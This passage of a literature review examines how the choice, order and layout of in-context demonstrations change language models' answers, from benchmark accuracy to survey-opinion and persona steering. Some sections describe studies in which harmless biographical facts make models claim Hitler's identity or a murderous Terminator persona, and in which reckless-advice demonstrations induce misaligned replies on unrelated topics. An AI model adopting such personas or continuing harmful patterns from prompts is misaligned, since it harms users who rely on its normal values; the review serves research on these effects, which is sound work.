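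| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 8 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 1.58 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 8 | 1.68 | 2.23 | 1.33 |

The ratio of selection sensitivity to order sensitivity was about 1.1 on the five tasks where the model chose from a fixed list of labels, and 1.46 on the two where it wrote out an answer. In mathematics, selection sensitivity was slightly lower than the classification average, but order sensitivity was lower by more, so the ratio was higher.

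Li and colleagues conclude that order can matter as much as selection. That is correct for the total variation, but the ratio would also be near 1 if no set or shuffle were better than another on average and each combination of the two produced different wrong answers. Accuracy would then vary equally across sets and across shuffles. In the overall figures, if no shuffle is consistently better than another, the consistent differences between sets have a standard deviation of only about √(2.25² − 1.97²) ≈ 1.1 points, and the rest of the variation comes from particular combinations. A user who found a good set of demonstrations would then gain little without also finding an order that suits it.

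Larger models tended to be less sensitive to order, with exceptions. Sensitivity fell from 2.2 points in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 1.2 in the largest tested. Among the Llama 3 models, the one with 8 billion parameters was the most sensitive, at 2.8 points, mainly because of its results on DBPedia. In a separate run with 128 orders, it averaged 32.6% on DBPedia and reached 64.3% with the best order, so order effects can still be very large in models newer than GPT-3.

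GPT-5 nano had the lowest ratio, 0.85, so order affected its accuracy more than selection did. Its order sensitivity of 2.3 points was not the highest, however, and it varied by task, from 0.9 points on NYT Locations and 1.0 on GSM8K to 6.1 on DBPedia. Because of this variation, a single figure for a model's order sensitivity may not apply to a new task, such as answering as a survey respondent.

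### How many answers change behind a two-point spread

Li and colleagues report accuracy but not flip rates, and newly correct and newly wrong answers can cancel out, as they did in *GUI-Perturbed*. A 2-point difference in accuracy on 500 test questions could come from ten changed answers or from more than a hundred.

A simple model shows how large the hidden part could be. Suppose that reordering moves a share f of the n answers between right and wrong, that both directions are equally likely, and that each answer changes independently. The difference in accuracy between two orders then has a standard deviation of √(f/n). For the average order sensitivity of 1.97 points, the difference between two random orders has a standard deviation of 1.97 × √2 ≈ 2.79 points. With n = 500,

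f = 500 × 0.0279² ≈ 0.39.

We would therefore expect Li and colleagues' average result if reordering switched about 39% of answers between right and wrong at random, but also if it switched only 2% or 3% of them, all in the same direction for any given pair of orders. Real changes are unlikely to be fully independent, so 39% is not an estimate of the flip rate, but we cannot rule it out from the accuracy figures alone.

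The spread also depends on how many questions the test has. If answers changed at random, as in this model, a test of 5,000 questions would reduce the standard deviation from 2 points to 0.6, although each answer would be as unstable as before. For the same reason, a steered model's average agreement with a respondent could look steady over a long questionnaire even if its answers to single questions depended heavily on the order of the examples.

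### Moving the whole block of demonstrations

Cobbina and Zhou kept five demonstrations in the same order and moved them through the prompt as a block. This is a change of format, but it also changes how far the demonstrations are from the question and which comes first. Chat models receive a system prompt, which contains standing instructions, followed by the user's message. They put the block at the start or end of the system prompt, or before or after the question in the user's message. They tested ten open instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on eight tasks.

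Putting the demonstrations after the question hurt performance the most. On MMLU, the ten models averaged between 68.7% and 69.5% accuracy with the three placements before the question, and 45.2% with the one after it. The differences among the first three were not statistically significant. Cobbina and Zhou recommend the start of the prompt as the most accurate and stable place for demonstrations, but their MMLU results support only putting them somewhere before the question.

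Causal attention may explain this. When the demonstrations come last, the model processes the question without access to them, and the text just before its answer is a demonstration about something else. Some of the scores also suggest that models stopped answering the question. Cohere's 8-billion-parameter model scored 93% with the demonstrations just before the question and 5% with them just after it. Guessing among MMLU's four options would score 25%, so losing the benefit of the examples doesn't by itself explain a score of 5%. The model may have continued the list of demonstrations or replied in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

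The largest models' scores changed much less on this task. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model scored between 81% and 83% on MMLU in all four placements, and Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter model scored between 77% and 81%. But Cobbina and Zhou found the opposite pattern for the same Llama model on GSM8K, where its score rose from 12 to 42 when the block moved from before the question to after it. That score measures overlap in wording with a reference solution, so the model's wording may have changed more than its arithmetic.

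Cobbina and Zhou also counted how many individual outputs changed when they moved the block of examples from its baseline position just before the question. For Qwen's 1.5-billion-parameter model on AG News, moving the block after the question changed 45.5% of the predictions and lowered accuracy from 69% to 56%. When Mistral's 8×7B model summarised news articles, moving the block to the start of the system prompt turned 37% of the summaries from incorrect to correct and 32% from correct to incorrect, so the total score rose by only 5 points. Summaries have no single right answer and are scored by overlap with a reference summary, so some of these changes may reflect differences in wording.

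On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, every model scored between 29% and 36% in every placement, and guessing would score about 33%. Placement hardly affected accuracy because the models were not doing the task, or at least not in a way that the scoring could detect, so the steady scores are not a good sign here.

### From ten demonstrations to a thousand

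Some models accept prompts long enough for hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) shuffled the demonstrations in such prompts for five classification tasks with 6 to 151 labels, mainly using models with about 7 billion parameters. On every task, shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed less than half as many answers as shuffling ten.

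Part of this improvement probably comes from learning the task. With 151 possible labels, ten demonstrations leave at least 141 of them unseen, so the model often has to guess, and guesses change easily. In one version of Llama 2, going from ten to 1,000 demonstrations raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points. These results therefore don't separate the direct benefit of having many demonstrations from the benefit of learning the task better.

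Bertsch and colleagues also tested grouping the demonstrations by label, an order that random shuffling would almost never produce. This made little difference in short prompts, where few demonstrations shared a label. With 1,169 demonstrations on Clinic-150, a task about sorting users' requests, it lowered accuracy by 25.7 points. They suggest that a demonstration is more useful when it is near demonstrations with different labels. A low flip rate under random shuffling therefore does not rule out a large effect from a systematic order. Someone who pastes in a respondent's questionnaire answers may create such an order by keeping the items grouped by topic, as they often are in questionnaires, or by sorting the answers by response.

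Adding demonstrations did not always reduce the variation between orders. Lu and colleagues found that in GPT-2 models it stayed high and sometimes increased. Those models accepted only short prompts, so the result does not conflict with the one for 1,000 demonstrations. At larger numbers, the exception is reasoning tasks. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* tested five random orders with up to 128 demonstrations and found that variation grew on mathematics and questions about detective stories, but not on classification. The growth appeared in both Qwen2.5-14B and the reasoning model Qwen3-14B.

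The written solutions in these demonstrations may explain the difference, since a model can follow a line of reasoning from one to the next. Length may also explain it. A geometry demonstration with its solution can be about 30 times as long as a customer query from a banking task, so 128 of them put far more text between the first demonstration and the question. Nobody seems to have separated the two explanations by padding short demonstrations to the length of long ones. Survey answers are more like the classification tasks because they are short and have no written solutions. Demonstrations that are long conversations in character may be more like the reasoning tasks.

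Gao and Gao expected training on many-shot prompts to strengthen the "brake" heads that counteract recency in Qwen3-4B, because recency lowers accuracy when there are many demonstrations. They trained one copy of the model on many-shot prompts and another on few-shot prompts, for 400 steps each. Disabling these heads had nearly the same effect in both copies, so the extra demonstrations had not strengthened them. Longer training might strengthen them, but so far there is no evidence that models learn to ignore order just from training on longer lists of examples.

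The favorable result with 1,000 demonstrations is of limited use for value steering, because few surveys ask anyone 1,000 questions. Sorensen and colleagues used at most 21 of a person's answers in their tests on individual survey respondents.

### Frontier models

Very few order tests have been run on the strongest models. Li and colleagues left out the full-size GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude models because of cost. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, both from 2024, between 50 and 3,000 demonstrations, but ran each prompt once, without reordering the demonstrations. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), which compares models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, treats the order of demonstrations as out of scope.

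Most recently, Paruchuri and colleagues found in a small test that shuffling demonstrations hardly affected two Gemini models' answers in school mathematics but changed many of their programming answers. The mathematics result agrees with GPT-5 nano's low sensitivity to example order on GSM8K. No published test on tasks with right answers appears to cover the frontier models released since then.

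It is reasonable to expect those models to be steadier on the older benchmarks, because a model that gets nearly every question right without help has few answers that a bad order could spoil, as with the largest GPT-3 on SST-2. But this stability depends on the model being able to answer correctly without demonstrations, and it has no information in advance about what a particular stranger thinks about immigration. A useful test of frontier models would therefore need tasks that they can do only by using the demonstrations, such as sorting items by a rule invented for the experiment.

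### Fixed labels and no competing character

In these experiments, a review has the same correct label whatever else is in the prompt, so Zhao and colleagues could tell that the model's cutoff should have been 0.68 and classify its preference for frequent labels as a bias. Half of the SST-2 test reviews are negative, so a model that favors "Positive" after three positive demonstrations is making a mistake.

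Suppose instead that a respondent has agreed with three out of four statements. The model may be right to lean towards "Agree" on the next one, because some people agree with most statements. To find out whether it leans too far, an experimenter needs the respondent's real answers to further questions, and one person's answers provide far less data than thousands of labelled reviews. Without those answers, reordering the examples can show that the model's predictions are inconsistent, but not which order represents the respondent more accurately.

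The demonstrations in these experiments also match what the model would do anyway. A review that praises a film is labeled "Positive", which a language model would already be likely to predict. An instruction-tuned model asked to answer as a particular person may have to set aside the opinions, caution and manner that its developer trained into it. The order of the demonstrations could then affect whether the model adopts the persona at all, as well as which answer it gives in that persona. Like a strong prior, a strong trained character might hide order effects, whereas they would be easier to see if the character and the demonstrations had similar influence. Sentiment and mathematics benchmarks cannot distinguish these possibilities, because their demonstrations never conflict with the model's training.

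## Experiments that change which examples are shown and how they are laid out

Persona steering often requires a model to give answers that its training discourages. Llama-2-7B-chat, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, matched a narcissist's answers on only 25% of a set of yes-or-no questions, although always answering "Yes" would have matched about 50%. In *PICLe*, Choi and Li (2024) looked for the three demonstrations that would best overcome this kind of resistance.

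### Three examples for each of 99 personas

The personas come from a dataset published by Anthropic and include agreeableness, psychopathy, opposition to immigration and a desire for more computing power. Each has 1,000 statements, half of which fit the persona. As in Bigelow and colleagues' work, the model's task is to answer "Yes" or "No" as the persona would. For each persona, Choi and Li kept 300 statements for testing and chose demonstrations from the other 700.

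Their method, PICLe, first trains a copy of the model on the persona's statements, which takes about a minute. It then gives each statement x the score

δ(x) = log p_persona(x) − log p_original(x),

where the two terms are the log-likelihoods of the statement under the trained copy and the original model. The three statements with the highest scores become the demonstrations, each with its correct "Yes" or "No". By Bayes' rule, the statement with the highest ratio P(x | persona) / P(x) raises the probability of the persona most.

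In an invented example, a bland statement might have a log-likelihood of −12 under the original model and −10 under the copy, for a score of 2. A long boast might have −60 and −48, for a score of 12, though it is much less likely under either model. Choi and Li found that PICLe tends to choose long, descriptive statements, which they take as a sign that it selects informative ones. Length may also raise the score directly, because the score is a sum over tokens with no correction for their number.

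With no demonstrations, Llama-2-7B gave the persona's answer to 65.5% of the test statements. Naming the persona in an instruction lowered this to 53.9%, and adding a one-sentence description raised it to 74.9%. Three demonstrations chosen by PICLe gave 88.1%, and three chosen by other rules gave between 69.8% and 84.6%. The table shows most of the rules. Its last two columns are for a larger Llama-2 model and Vicuna, which other developers trained from Llama-2.

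| How the three examples were chosen | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B, fitting statements only | Llama-2-13B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 79.7 | 91.5 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| Most similar to the test statement | 84.6 | 92.4 | 62.9 | 71.5 |
| Model least certain of its answer | 69.8 | 88.6 | 64.5 | 76.1 |
| Model most certain of its answer | 77.3 | 92.0 | 70.1 | 71.6 |
| Most varied | 78.2 | 92.1 | 69.8 | 69.1 |
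| Most likely under the original model | 71.8 | 87.0 | 64.4 | 68.0 |
| PICLe | 88.1 | 93.1 | 76.0 | 78.6 |

In the "fitting statements only" column, every rule could choose only statements that the persona would endorse. The range across rules narrowed from 18 points to 6, and random selection from this restricted pool beat PICLe's selection from the full pool. Scores near 90% have less room to vary, but that can't fully explain the narrowing, because every rule improved. Much of the original spread seems to come from how many "No" examples each rule picked.

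The selected statements support this. Choi and Li list them for six personas. By my count of their labels, 16 of the 18 statements PICLe selected fit the persona, compared with 4 of the 18 that were most likely under the original model. For narcissism, selecting the most likely statements gave "I still have a lot to learn", "It's not all about me" and "It's not about me", each with the answer "No". These are correct demonstrations, but people who are not narcissists might reject some of the statements too. For a persona that wants a physical body, the same method selected "I am a human", which an ordinary AI assistant would also reject.

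The correct answer is "No" for half of the test statements, so a model that only copied the "Yes" label from its three examples would score 50%. The actual score was 91.5%, so copying the label does not fully explain the improvement.

The ranking of the other selection rules varied by model. Choosing the examples the model was least certain about was the worst rule for Llama-2-7B but the best alternative to PICLe for Vicuna. Choosing by similarity was the best alternative for Llama-2-7B but the worst for Llama-2-13B, where only PICLe beat random selection. The advantage of choosing well shrank as the number of examples grew. With ten examples, Llama-2-7B scored 87.9% with random selection and 92.3% with PICLe.

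The main experiments do not test order. Order is described in an appendix as having a "non-trivial impact" on performance, but the appendix gives no figures for this. The highest-scoring example always came last, next to the question, so the 88.1% is a result for one arrangement, which would be favourable if the model has a recency bias. The random rule drew new examples for every test statement, so its 79.7% is an average over many sets and doesn't show how much results vary from one set to another.

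PICLe needs hundreds of statements about the persona and access to the model's weights. Choenni and Shutova take their examples from survey answers instead, and IROTE optimises a written self-description.

### Random and targeted examples of moral judgement

Demonstrations can change how a model judges as well as which side it takes. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, mainly study a way of training models to argue about moral dilemmas. For comparison, they gave four demonstrations to Google's small Gemma-4 4B model without this training. The demonstrations were either random examples from the same kind of task or examples targeted at the fault being tested, such as siding with whoever is asking.

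One test uses 587 dilemmas on which people largely agree. The model called 5 of them irresolvable without demonstrations, 32 with targeted demonstrations, and 103 (18%) with random ones. The demonstrations also came from uncontroversial dilemmas, so they did not simply show the model hard cases.

| | No examples | Four random | Four targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed dilemmas called irresolvable, out of 587 | 5 | 103 | 32 |
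| Verdict changes when the options swap places, contested dilemmas | 14.3% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Sides with the narrator whichever party is narrating | 45.3% | 48.8% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the narrator's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 81.4% | 29.0% |

Even random demonstrations made the model's answers much less sensitive to the order of the options (second row), but they also made it slightly more likely to side with the narrator and far more likely to accept the narrator's framing. An experimenter who measured only stability would have concluded that any four examples improve moral judgement.

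The framing figures are the least certain. The small model scored its own replies, and by its scores 5.2% of the replies given without demonstrations accepted the framing. By a larger Gemma model's scores, 54.3% of those replies did. The larger model did not score the replies given with demonstrations, so the true increase could be much smaller. There is also only one figure for random demonstrations, and four other random examples, or the same four in another order, might have given a different result.

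### Harmless facts that change who the model claims to be

Demonstrations that express no values can still change the values in a model's answers. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Berczi, Kim and colleagues describe giving Llama 3.3 70B biographical questions answered as Adolf Hitler would have answered them. Each answer was true and harmless, such as being born in Austria near the German border, and none named him. The researchers then asked the model five questions about its identity, including its name and its parents' names, 20 times each.

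With about 6 facts in the prompt, half of the model's answers matched Hitler's, and with 15 nearly all did. The S-shaped formula of Bigelow and colleagues fitted this rise well. Another model also rated how well aligned the answers to unrelated questions were, on a scale of 100. The rating fell from about 92 to 53 on five questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, but only from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38, so the five questions exaggerate the general change.

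The content of the facts mattered at least as much as their number. Even 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names produced essentially no new persona, although fine-tuning on such data had produced one in earlier work. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the examples have to point to a coherent character who is well represented in the model's training data. Susceptibility also depended on the combination of model and persona. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 kept more of its usual values than Llama did when shown the Hitler facts, but it took on the murderous version of the Terminator in about 44% of answers after a single example.

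These results are early, and a model that claims an identity has not necessarily changed deeply. Someone who read ten answers by one person and then the question "What is your name?" would naturally continue the pattern by giving that person's name. Berczi and colleagues note that the model sometimes shows awareness that it is imitating someone. The change in unrelated answers is harder to dismiss as pattern completion. It matters for value steering because biographical details that an experimenter adds for realism could affect a simulated respondent's opinions. Berczi and colleagues vary the number of facts but don't report the effect of reordering them.

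In a further test, half of the demonstrations were Hitler facts with a marker before and after each one, and half were ordinary AI-assistant answers without markers. The model identified as Hitler nearly every time when the new question had the markers, but stayed closer to its usual character when it didn't. The demonstrations were the same in both cases, so this detail of layout determined which persona the model adopted. Moving the markers to the assistant answers reversed the pattern.

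### Changing only the layout

Those markers separated two characters in the prompt, but other layout changes have no such use. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the punctuation, spacing, capitalization and numbering of prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They kept the same demonstrations in the same order for each task, so their results measure only sensitivity to format.

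With ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst accuracy was 7.5 points. The paper's best-known figure is a gap of 76 points for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The paper also reports a gap of 87.6 points for the 70-billion-parameter version, with one demonstration and 320 formats to choose from. In a task that asks what type of stereotype a passage contains, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

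The median gap was 17.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter model with 320 formats and 6.4 points for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose largest gap was 56.2 points. With five demonstrations, the larger Llama model still had a gap of at least 31 points on a quarter of the tasks.

No format was good for every model. When one of two Llama 2 models beat the other by at least 2 points, changing the format made the other model win by at least 2 points about 14% of the time. The combined effect of small edits was also unpredictable. When Sclar and colleagues made two successive edits to a format, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases. That is as often as it would if the three formats' accuracies were in random order. An experimenter therefore can't find a safe layout by improving one detail at a time.

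### How much of the spread comes from scoring?

The scoring method affected the results of those experiments. A single small edit changed accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases when the model's reply had to begin with the exact answer, but in 11% when the score came from the probabilities of the permitted answers.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how replies are scored. Comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D can give a wrong result if the model would have started its reply with "The answer is", and searching for exact words can miss a correct paraphrase. The researchers gave seven models the same questions in 12 wordings and answer formats, and had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

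The scoring method could greatly affect how much results varied across the 12 versions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judged the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of four open models also became much more consistent, with the average correlation between versions rising from 0.30 to 0.92. The two methods gave similar results on competition mathematics, where the ordinary scoring program could already recognise equivalent expressions.

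But individual answers were less stable than these averages. People checked the replies to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. For 73% of the questions, all 12 versions were right or all 12 were wrong, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence of stability. The other 27% were answered correctly in some versions and incorrectly in others. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, where the standard deviation was half a point, the result changed on 7 of the 50 questions.

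*Flaw or Artifact?* did not vary demonstrations, so it doesn't directly test order effects. The objection seems strongest for results such as the 5% accuracy that Cobbina and Zhou measured when the demonstrations came after the question, since the model may have replied in an unreadable form. It is weaker for the recency bias that Zhao and colleagues found. A model that answers "Negative" to a positive review is clearly wrong, and a judge would mark it wrong too.

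Later work has not settled the matter. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still describes prompt sensitivity as well documented and says it doesn't vanish with scale. But the studies it cites for this are from 2024, and one of its examples is a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for a Llama 2 model. They don't show how much sensitivity would remain in current models with better scoring.

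Scoring also affects persona experiments. Choi and Li counted any reply other than "Yes" or "No" as wrong. On Llama-2-13B, adding a description of the persona lowered agreement from 55.4% to 28.7%, well below the score for always answering "Yes", so the model was probably often replying in some other form. Demonstrations may have helped partly by showing the model how to reply. A judge could interpret a free-form reply, but for values it could only identify which option the reply supports, not whether a particular respondent would have chosen it.

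### The same words as conduct or as evidence

A prompt can also present the same text either as behaviour to continue or as information to consult. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, using reckless advice on finance and extreme sports. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour on a narrow topic spreads to unrelated ones.

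Each prompt contained eight harmful answers. In one version, each answer was paired with its question as a demonstration, and a new question followed for the model to answer. In the other, the answers appeared word for word as document excerpts, without their questions. Liu, Wang and colleagues then asked 64 questions, many of them on unrelated topics such as wishes, philosophy and creative writing, and another model judged the replies. The main test used ten sets of eight answers for each topic.

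With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, demonstrations produced misaligned replies more often than documents did, by about 30 percentage points for finance and 32 for sports. This was true for every set of answers, but the gap ranged from 11 to 41 points for finance and from 20 to 44 for sports. Nearly all of this variation comes from the demonstration prompts, because the rate with documents stayed below 1%. This suggests that the effect of demonstrations depends considerably on which answers are shown, though some of the variation may be due to chance or to order, since each new set of answers also came in its own order.

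Further tests on the finance answers separated the effect of the layout from that of the task it implied. Restoring the question-and-answer layout had no effect if a label described the pairs as bad examples or as other people's cases. A log of an assistant's earlier answers produced only 3.9% misaligned replies. When the prompt also asked the model to continue in the same style, the rate rose from 3.9% to 52.3% for the log and from 0% to 68.0% for the documents. The same request with safe advice produced no misaligned replies. Both harmful content and a cue to continue it were necessary, and the cue could be an instruction or an open slot after a series of demonstrations.

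Ordinary formatting mattered less. Liu, Wang and colleagues wrote the prompts in four styles, including a plain transcript and the markup language XML, and tested them on a separate set of questions designed to bring out bad traits. The conclusion was the same in all four styles, with the gap between demonstrations and documents ranging from 53 to 58 points for finance and from 51 to 68 for sports. These gaps are larger than in the main test because of the questions used.

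The effect varies greatly by model. xAI's Grok 4.1 also had a gap between demonstrations and documents. When asked to continue the pattern, Grok did so fairly often if the advice appeared as its own earlier replies (35% for finance), but almost never if it appeared as the output of a software tool. Gemini followed both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 had no gap. In Gemini, the gap for finance was largest with two to eight examples and shrank in longer prompts as the model refused more often. A formula in which every added example strengthens the persona would not predict this.

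The invented survey respondent's four opinions could be presented as answered questions or as notes in a file about that person. The instruction to answer as this person would is a cue to continue, so the notes might steer the model nearly as well as the answered questions. The results for documents with an added instruction suggest this, but ordinary survey opinions are less likely to trigger refusals than reckless advice, and nobody appears to have compared the two formats using survey opinions. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* also kept the answers in the same order within each comparison, so it did not test whether order matters less when opinions are presented as notes.

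## Experiments that reorder examples of values and conduct

Few researchers have reordered demonstrations of opinions, judgements or conduct. Some report almost no effect, and others report a large one. They use very different measures, and a measure can fail to detect a real order effect.

### Five survey answers before a question

In *Self-Alignment*, Choenni and Shutova (2025) tried to move models towards the majority opinion of a country. They used 237 statements adapted from the World Values Survey, each with a blank and two answer options, such as "Religion is _ to me" with "important" or "unimportant". Before each statement they put five others, completed with the answer that most people in the country gave. Where the survey used a ten-point scale, they counted 1 to 5 as one answer and 6 to 10 as the other.

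They compared four rules for choosing the five demonstrations:

- any statements from the survey, at random;
- random statements from the same survey category, such as migration or religious values;
- the statements in the same category whose wording overlaps most with the test statement;
- the statements with the most overlapping wording in the whole survey.

Choenni and Shutova drew ten responses to each prompt and counted how many gave the majority answer. Without demonstrations, Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, gave at least one minority answer on 117 of the 237 statements when the target was the United States. They called these statements misaligned and tried to correct only those. A statement counted as improved if the majority answer became more frequent. The fourth rule did best, improving 73% of the misaligned statements, leaving 9% unchanged and making 18% worse.

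Going from two majority answers in ten to three counts as an improvement, and so does going from two to ten. Choenni and Shutova therefore also calculated the reduction in error,

(original error − new error) / original error,

where the error is the share of responses that differ from the majority answer. If eight responses in ten were wrong without demonstrations and two are wrong with them, the reduction is 75%. Under every rule except the fully random one, most reductions were between 80% and 100%.

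That figure overstates the improvement for two reasons. It covers only the statements that improved, leaving out any that got worse. It also counts a change from one wrong response in ten to none as a 100% reduction, which can happen by chance. A model that gives the majority answer 90% of the time will give it ten times out of ten in about 35% of runs, so some misaligned statements would improve if an experimenter ran the same prompt again.

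To test order, Choenni and Shutova kept the fourth rule and randomly shuffled the demonstrations "for each draw". Alignment again improved on 73% of the statements, and they concluded that the method is not very sensitive to order. The test covered one model, in English, with American opinion as the target. In the main experiment, which covered five models and fourteen languages, the share of statements on which alignment improved ranged from 49% to 76%.

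### Equal totals can hide different answers

The published total does not show whether order affects which statements improve, because two orders can each improve 73% of the statements without improving the same ones. Out of 100 statements, the two groups of 73 must share at least 73 + 73 − 100 = 46. With that minimum overlap, each order would improve 27 statements that the other does not, so the outcome would depend on order for 54 statements. If the two orders succeeded independently, they would share about 53 improvements, and about 39 statements would improve under only one order. If order had no effect, they would share all 73, apart from random variation between responses.

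Shuffling the demonstrations at each draw makes the test even weaker. If a draw means one of the ten responses, each statement's score is an average over as many as ten orders. Suppose the model gives the majority answer to a statement twice in ten responses without demonstrations, and that with them, half of the 120 possible orders make it give that answer every time and the other half make it never do so. Ten shuffled prompts would produce about five majority answers, so the statement would count as improved even though the order had determined every response. A user who kept one prompt would get the majority answer either every time or never.

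If a draw instead means one set of demonstrations, each statement had a single new order, and the results were averaged across statements. Either way, the test shows that the benefit of the demonstrations doesn't depend on one favorable order, which matters to anyone who wants to use the method on many questions. It doesn't show whether the answer to a given question stays the same when the order changes. To test that, Choenni and Shutova would have had to run the same statement repeatedly under each of two or more fixed orders and compare the results statement by statement.

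Their examples of successful steering do suggest that Llama3-8B can do more than repeat the nearest answer. In one prompt, all five demonstrations favoured immigration, but three began "I agree" and two "I disagree", because some of the statements were positive about immigration and others negative. The last demonstration agreed that immigration fills important job vacancies. The model then answered that it disagreed that immigration increases the risk of terrorism, so it had followed the shared opinion rather than the most recent word. In rare cases, though, the model's written explanation of its answer gave a cruder rule, such as agreeing when the previous statements agreed. A model that worked by that rule would be much more sensitive to reordering.

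### Sixty answers from one politician

Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, used candidates' answers to a voting-advice website's questionnaire from before the 2023 Swiss election. For each of the 192 respondents who won seats in parliament, they put the politician's yes-or-no answers to 60 policy questions in a prompt and asked the model to predict that politician's answer to one of seven questions about values. One of these was whether "everyone benefits from a free market economy" in the long term.

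The larger models clearly used the demonstrations. Llama 3.1 405B predicted 88.8% of the answers correctly, compared with 61.6% for always giving the politicians' majority answer.

Their main measure, bias, is the model's average probability of "yes" minus the share of politicians who actually said "yes". They calculated it for the original order of the questionnaire and for six random permutations. Three of the six kept the original last question next to the value question, and three put a different one there. Even with 60 demonstrations, bias was sensitive to their position, and the last one had a strong influence. Bias was also sensitive to removing some of the demonstrations, although removal also changes the length of the prompt and the information the model has about the politician.

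This is the closest published test to the case of the invented survey respondent. Its result can understate how much reordering changes individual predictions, because bias is an average over many politicians and changes in opposite directions cancel out. If reordering moves the average by 5 percentage points, the predictions for individual politicians must have moved by at least 5 points on average, and possibly by far more.

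One possible explanation is that the models partly copy the last answer. Suppose 30% of the politicians say "yes" to the last question, and an experimenter replaces it with one to which 80% say "yes". A model that gave the last answer a weight of one tenth would raise its average probability of "yes" by 5 percentage points, whatever the value question was about. Haller and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also plot the reordering results without a table of values, and three permutations of each kind are too few to separate the effect of the last position from the effects of the other moves.

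### Examples on which people disagree

Whether a message is hateful or sexist is partly a question of values, and people who label such messages often disagree. In *Seeing All Sides*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters could reproduce the spread of human judgements on five tasks: hate speech, offensive language and abusive language in English, sexism in Arabic, and irony in Italian.

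One experiment tested a curriculum order, with the easy demonstrations first. Difficulty was measured by the entropy of the human labels, which is zero when all annotators agree and highest when they split evenly. A random order did better than the curriculum on all five tasks. The model's distribution of answers was closer to the human one by Jensen-Shannon divergence, and its cross-entropy, which penalizes giving low probability to the labels people chose, was lower.

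The result is hard to interpret. Muscato and colleagues used one demonstration per class on two-class tasks, so only two orders were possible, and a truly random order would match the curriculum half of the time. With the same two demonstrations, random order could beat the curriculum by some margin only if the reverse order beat it by twice that margin. But they say the random condition drew a new training example for each class on every run, so the examples changed along with the order, and that change alone could explain the advantage.

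Order is also confounded with label here, because with two demonstrations, putting the disputed one last determines which label comes last. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco (2025) found that toxic messages tend to attract more disagreement than harmless ones, in a group of datasets that includes two of the same five. A curriculum would then often put the toxic example next to the question, and a model with a recency bias would label too many messages toxic. This is a guess, but counting how often each label came last would be enough to check it.

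In one version of their prompts, Muscato and colleagues gave the answer in each demonstration as a list of the annotators' separate votes, such as 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. The order of the votes is arbitrary, but a model might be sensitive to it too, a question they leave to future work. The same problem would arise for anyone who steers a model with lists of individual survey responses.

Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco ran a cleaner comparison, using prompts with 20 demonstrations, ten toxic and ten harmless. They either put all the harmless messages before the toxic ones or shuffled them. They tested both orders with three kinds of demonstration (ambiguous, difficult and randomly chosen), six models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and five English datasets, which makes 90 pairs of scores. The scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to a model's performance on the toxic and harmless classes,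 regardless of how common each is.

The median gap between the published scores for the sorted and shuffled versions is about 1.7 points. This is close to the variation on tasks with right answers in Li and colleagues' experiments, where two random orders would typically differ by about 1.9 points of accuracy if scores are roughly normally distributed. But the gap is more than 6 points in ten of the 90 pairs. The largest gap, 20 points, is unreliable because one of the scores used to calculate it is impossible for a test set of 18 hateful tweets and 150 others.

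A more believable large gap appears in Llama3-8B's results on a dataset of offensive tweets, where it scored 0.690 with ambiguous demonstrations in sorted order and 0.546 with them shuffled. Working back from the F1 scores and class sizes, the model must have labeled about 53% of the tweets offensive in the sorted order and about 76% in the shuffled order, compared with a true share of 33%. A simple recency bias would produce the opposite pattern, since the sorted prompt had ten offensive tweets just before the question. Perhaps the ten harmless tweets at the start had extra influence, which would be compatible with the experiments of Pham and colleagues, or perhaps something about that particular shuffle misled the model.

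Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco suggest that the better order depends on the size of the model. Their scores do show a pattern:

| Model size (parameters) | Shuffled better | Sorted better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 25 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 or 8 billion | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| 70 or 72 billion | 14 | 15 | 1 |

The pattern is regular enough to take seriously, but the evidence is too limited to rely on. The experiment used only two models of each size and one shuffle per dataset, so the 30 comparisons in a row are far from independent. Another shuffle could have done better or worse than the sorted order for reasons unrelated to size. The target was also a single agreed label for each message, so the experiment measures whether models agree with the usual verdict and provides little evidence about steering them towards a particular person's view.

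### Emotional tone and conduct

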